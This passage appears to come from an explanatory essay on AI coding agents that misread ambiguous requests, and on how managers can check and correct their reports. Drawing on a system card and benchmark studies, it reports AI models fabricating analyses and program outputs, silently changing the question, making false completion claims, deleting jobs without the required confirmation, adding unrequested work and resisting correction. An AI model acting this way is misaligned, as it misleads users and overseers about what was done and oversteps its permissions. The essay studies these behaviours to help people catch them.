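Taherkhani and colleagues also sorted 100 invalid tests by cause. Of these, 28 expected behavior nobody had requested, 15 came from misunderstanding what the function should do, 12 from misreading an edge case, and 12 from an ambiguous or incomplete description. They argue that agreement is good at catching such errors because a mistaken test will probably fail on carefully written code. This is true only if the code doesn't contain the same mistake. They acknowledge that the method may fail when several wrong outputs are consistent with each other.

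The disagreement that ConVerTest filters out is useful when a request is ambiguous. An agent could keep both purchase tests, show the manager one of them, and ask whether the coat buyer should stay. ClarifyGPT similarly turns differences between programs into questions.

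## Reporting the result and judging whether the work is done

Whoever writes the checks, the manager will probably judge the job from the agent's final report. Suppose the mailing-list agent has deleted the 200 customers with no login for 90 days. The shop's old test, which expects recent buyers to stay on the list, now fails, but the agent has decided that it is out of date. The agent might report:

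> I've removed the 200 inactive customers from the mailing list, which now has 800 names. All my tests pass, and the script is ready to use again next month.

The agent's report is all true if "inactive" means what the agent took it to mean, and the agent's records support it. The agent left out the old test because it considered that test irrelevant, not to hide anything. But the manager will take the report to mean that everyone who hasn't bought anything for a year is gone. That would be a claim about what the manager intended, and the agent has evidence only that the script follows the agent's own reading of the task.

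As in a restatement, the word "inactive" hides the mistake, and stating the login rule would give the manager a chance to spot it.

### Mistaken claims and deceptive ones

Anthropic tests its models for both deliberate deception and false claims of success. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document about the model's abilities and safety, defines "user deception" as intentionally deceiving a user unprompted. It defines a "false completion claim" as claiming that a task is complete, successful or verified when it isn't, which includes sincere mistakes.

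Anthropic tested Opus 5 and three earlier Claude models in about 3,200 sessions each. One AI model set up the situations and another scored the behavior. Opus 5 misled users about as often as the earlier models, or less often. The largest reductions were in deception, important omissions and failure to disclose its own bad or careless work. The scores depend on which situations Anthropic chose, so they are useful for comparing models but don't show how often false claims occur in ordinary work.

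This kind of test can catch a false claim when something in the session contradicts it. In the mailing-list session, nothing would contradict the agent's claim unless the manager explained what "inactive" meant, so the test probably misses many sincere misreadings.

Anthropic's review of training sessions found that Claude had made claims inconsistent with its own records. Given a puzzle about a folded cube, Claude guessed the answer because the puzzle looked familiar, then gave the user an analysis it had never done. It also sometimes invented the output of programs it hadn't run. In a habit closer to the mailing-list case, Claude sometimes silently solved a different version of a problem that it thought contained a typo. Its answer could be right for that version, but the user wouldn't know that Claude had changed the question.

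In a separate test, Opus 5 noticed every planted flaw when it analyzed data with somebody else's code. These errors were obvious and already there before it started, so they were probably much easier to notice than a misreading of its own.

### What an accurate report contains

The agent could have described the same work like this:

> I deleted 200 of the 1,000 customers on the mailing list, everyone who hadn't logged in for 90 days. You didn't define "inactive", and I chose that rule without asking you. I didn't look at anyone's orders, or at whether they open your emails. I wrote three tests, and they all pass, but I took their expected results from the login rule, so they show that the script follows the rule, not that it's the rule you want. One of the shop's existing tests, which expects recent buyers to stay on the list, now fails. It passed before I installed the script, so my change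 caused the failure. I haven't edited the test, and I don't know whether you still want what it requires. I saved a copy of the old list, so I can restore anyone you want back.

The agent has made the same mistake, but the manager now has a good chance of noticing it from the rule, the unchecked orders or the failing test.

An agent should also disclose what it took as permission. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude was told to get explicit confirmation before deleting anything. It decided that the user's earlier request to "clean up the batch" was confirmation enough, and deleted 120 jobs without asking. Opus 5 also often added fixes and files that nobody had requested. In the sessions Anthropic read in full, Opus 5 always disclosed these additions, though sometimes only partly.

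An agent that reports "all 12 tests pass" should also say where the expected results came from, because the strength of the evidence depends on it. Suppose the manager supplied two of the results, one came from last year's script, and the agent worked out the other nine from its own reading of the task. Only the first three provide much evidence that the reading is right.

The list of things the agent didn't check is the hardest part to write, because an agent can't list a possibility it hasn't thought of. But it can name the information it had and didn't use, such as the order and email columns in the customer table.

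An agent should report every failing check and give its evidence for setting any of them aside. As described earlier, agents often dismiss failures without running the test on the code from before their change. Sometimes the test is at fault. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a task where many valid solutions fail because the tests try to load a function by a name that the request never mentions. An agent that hit this error could quote the message and point out that the name isn't in the request, and the user could check both in a minute.

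Too much disclosure can make the important information hard to find. Anthropic found that Opus 5 sometimes confessed to problems in an over-dramatic or distracting way. If the manager has to read two pages of apologies and minor caveats before the login rule, they may never reach it. The agent should state the rule first and can leave routine details in the log.

### Passing tests and being accepted

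People may reject work even after it passes tests that the agent didn't write. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organization METR, four maintainers of open-source Python projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents. The agents used five models from 2024 and 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked on 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of their changes had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change into the project, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

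They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 34% would become 50%. Acceptance rates averaged 35 points below the test scores before the adjustment and 24 points below after it. Even with the adjustment, METR estimates that about half of the changes that passed the tests wouldn't be merged.

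Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but had quality problems, such as ignoring the project's standards. A maintainer wants code that other people can work on, even if the issue doesn't say so, so quality can be part of what the maintainer intended. METR didn't record how many rejections came from an agent misunderstanding the issue.

The review is now mostly outdated as a measure of what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. Review co-author Joel Becker says in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* that AI is improving fast enough to close even large gaps quickly.

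A newer study, *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026), found a similar gap with security bugs. It gave agents 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects and checked whether each patch stopped the crash, kept the project's existing tests passing, and passed the tests that the developers had added with their own fix.

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the existing tests | Passed the developers' new tests |
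|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches failed the developers' new tests.

One of the bugs was in PHP's range() function, which lists the values between two endpoints. It crashed on range(9.9, []), where the second endpoint is an empty list. A defensive patch could make the function report an error whenever it was about to treat a non-text value as text. This would stop the crash and pass the existing tests, but also reject range(9.9, '0'), which PHP is supposed to accept. The developers' patch keeps that call working, and their new test checks that it does. An agent that read "fix this bug" as "stop this crash" could test the defensive patch on the crashing input, run the old tests, and sincerely report that it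 had fixed the bug.

When a patch stops the crash but breaks part of the feature, a user who believes the report has no reason to look for the calls the patch broke. Le and colleagues argue that such a patch is "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That goes too far for the PHP example, where the defensive patch does remove the crash.

Some patches that failed the new tests may have been good fixes, since developers' tests can also require details that a valid solution doesn't need. We therefore can't tell from the 33 failures how many times the model misunderstood a bug.

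The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4.0 a readable program that triggered the bug, for each of the 62 bugs in the Go language. The share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. Seeing the check helped the agent pass it much more than it helped it produce the fix the developers wanted.

*PatchBench* (2026) reports that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed the crash test on 97.3% of the 300 security bugs in an older benchmark. But it warns that a patch can pass by hiding the crash or breaking normal behavior, and that the model may have memorized published fixes.

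### What to inspect first

Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* advises buyers of patching tools to ask whether a score covers only the crash or also the maintainers' tests. The manager can similarly ask what the mailing-list agent's tests required, but there is a quicker place to start:

1. Read the rule the agent used, and compare it with what you wanted.
2. Check one or two cases whose right answers you know from somewhere other than the agent.
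3. Look at the test results, including failures and where the expected results came from.

The rule comes first because the test results hardly matter if the rule is wrong. The cases follow, since a wrong rule can sound reasonable.

The manager should decide what ought to happen to a customer before looking at what the agent did. The choice of customer also affects the chance of finding a mistake. A customer picked at random from the 850 who bought something in the last year has only a 13% chance of having been wrongly removed, compared with 55% for one picked from the 200 the agent removed. To find customers the agent wrongly kept, the manager could pick someone who hasn't bought anything for over a year, who has a 40% chance of still being on the list. Checking one removed customer and one lapsed buyer would expose a mistake about 73% of the time.

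Inspection takes time, so it isn't always worthwhile. In this invented calculation, 20% of jobs are based on a misreading, and the three steps take 1, 3 and 10 minutes. They catch 50%, 60% and 20%, respectively, of the misreadings remaining when the user reaches that step.

| Step | Cost | Chance of a misreading before the step | Expected saving if a mistake costs 1 hour | Expected saving if a mistake costs 20 hours |
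|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the rule | 1 min | 20% | 6 min | 120 min |
| Check two known cases | 3 min | 11% | 4 min | 80 min |
| Study the test results | 10 min | 5% | 0.6 min | 11 min |

If a mistake would waste an hour, the manager should read the rule, check two cases, and stop. Studying the tests is worth the time only if a mistake would waste about 20 hours or more. This calculation leaves out coding slips, which tests are better at finding, and checking for failed tests takes only seconds.

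If a mistake would take five minutes to fix, even reading the rule takes more time than it saves (one minute against an expected 30 seconds). The user might as well start using the work, especially if any mistake would be obvious immediately. The manager can also skip the known cases if they supplied the right answers beforehand and the agent's report shows that the script produces them.

If the agent can't undo an action, the user should go through these steps on a trial run first, because even a perfect report won't help much once the names have been deleted.

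### Sending the work back

When the manager finds a mistake, the wording of the complaint affects what the agent fixes. Liu and colleagues tested this with TiGanEval, the benchmark described earlier in which the user understands only part of what the job requires. The agent could submit its work up to four times. After a failed submission, the simulated user described one problem they saw, such as a customer charged twice, but didn't state the underlying requirement.

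Averaged over the eight leading models, the first submission met every requirement in 15% of attempts. This rose to 43% after up to four submissions. When the models had the full requirements from the start, they succeeded 74% of the time with a single submission. Writing a plan first didn't help any of the three models tested this way.

When the user's complaint pointed to a requirement, the leading models met it in the next submission 45% of the time, in the one after that 15% of the time, and in neither 40% of the time. The same models met 84% of the requirements in that last group when the original instructions spelled them out, so their main difficulty seems to have been working out the rule from the complaint.

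In one task, the user complained that a program had finished reading a response without releasing its network connection. The program also had to release the connection if reading failed or stopped partway through. An agent could fix the case in the complaint, test that case and miss the other two. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in 11 of the 100 failed attempts they examined. In another 25, the agent kept defending a rule it had made up instead of the one the project documented.

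GPT-5.6 Sol was especially resistant to correction on a task to check server settings every night. When the user complained about how it recorded problems, it fixed the first symptom. When another symptom of the same fault appeared, it twice rechecked its work against its own interpretation and resubmitted it unchanged. Each submission met two of the five requirements.

If the manager writes only "You shouldn't have removed the customer who bought a coat", the agent might restore only that customer and add a test for them. A better message would be "Keep everyone who has bought something in the last 12 months, and remove everyone else." If the manager can't state a rule, they can ask the agent what its new rule is and who else it affects, then check a different customer.

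This may matter even more for work that the agent can't run. Without the full requirements, the leading models' first submissions earned 56% to 81% of the scores they got with full information on software tasks, but only 30% to 66% on research tasks. Liu and colleagues explain that a broken software requirement often shows up when the program runs, while the agent has to find a research requirement by reading the records.

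TiGanEval's simulated user always saw a problem after a failed submission, but the marketing manager may not, because customers who stop getting the shop's emails are unlikely to complain.
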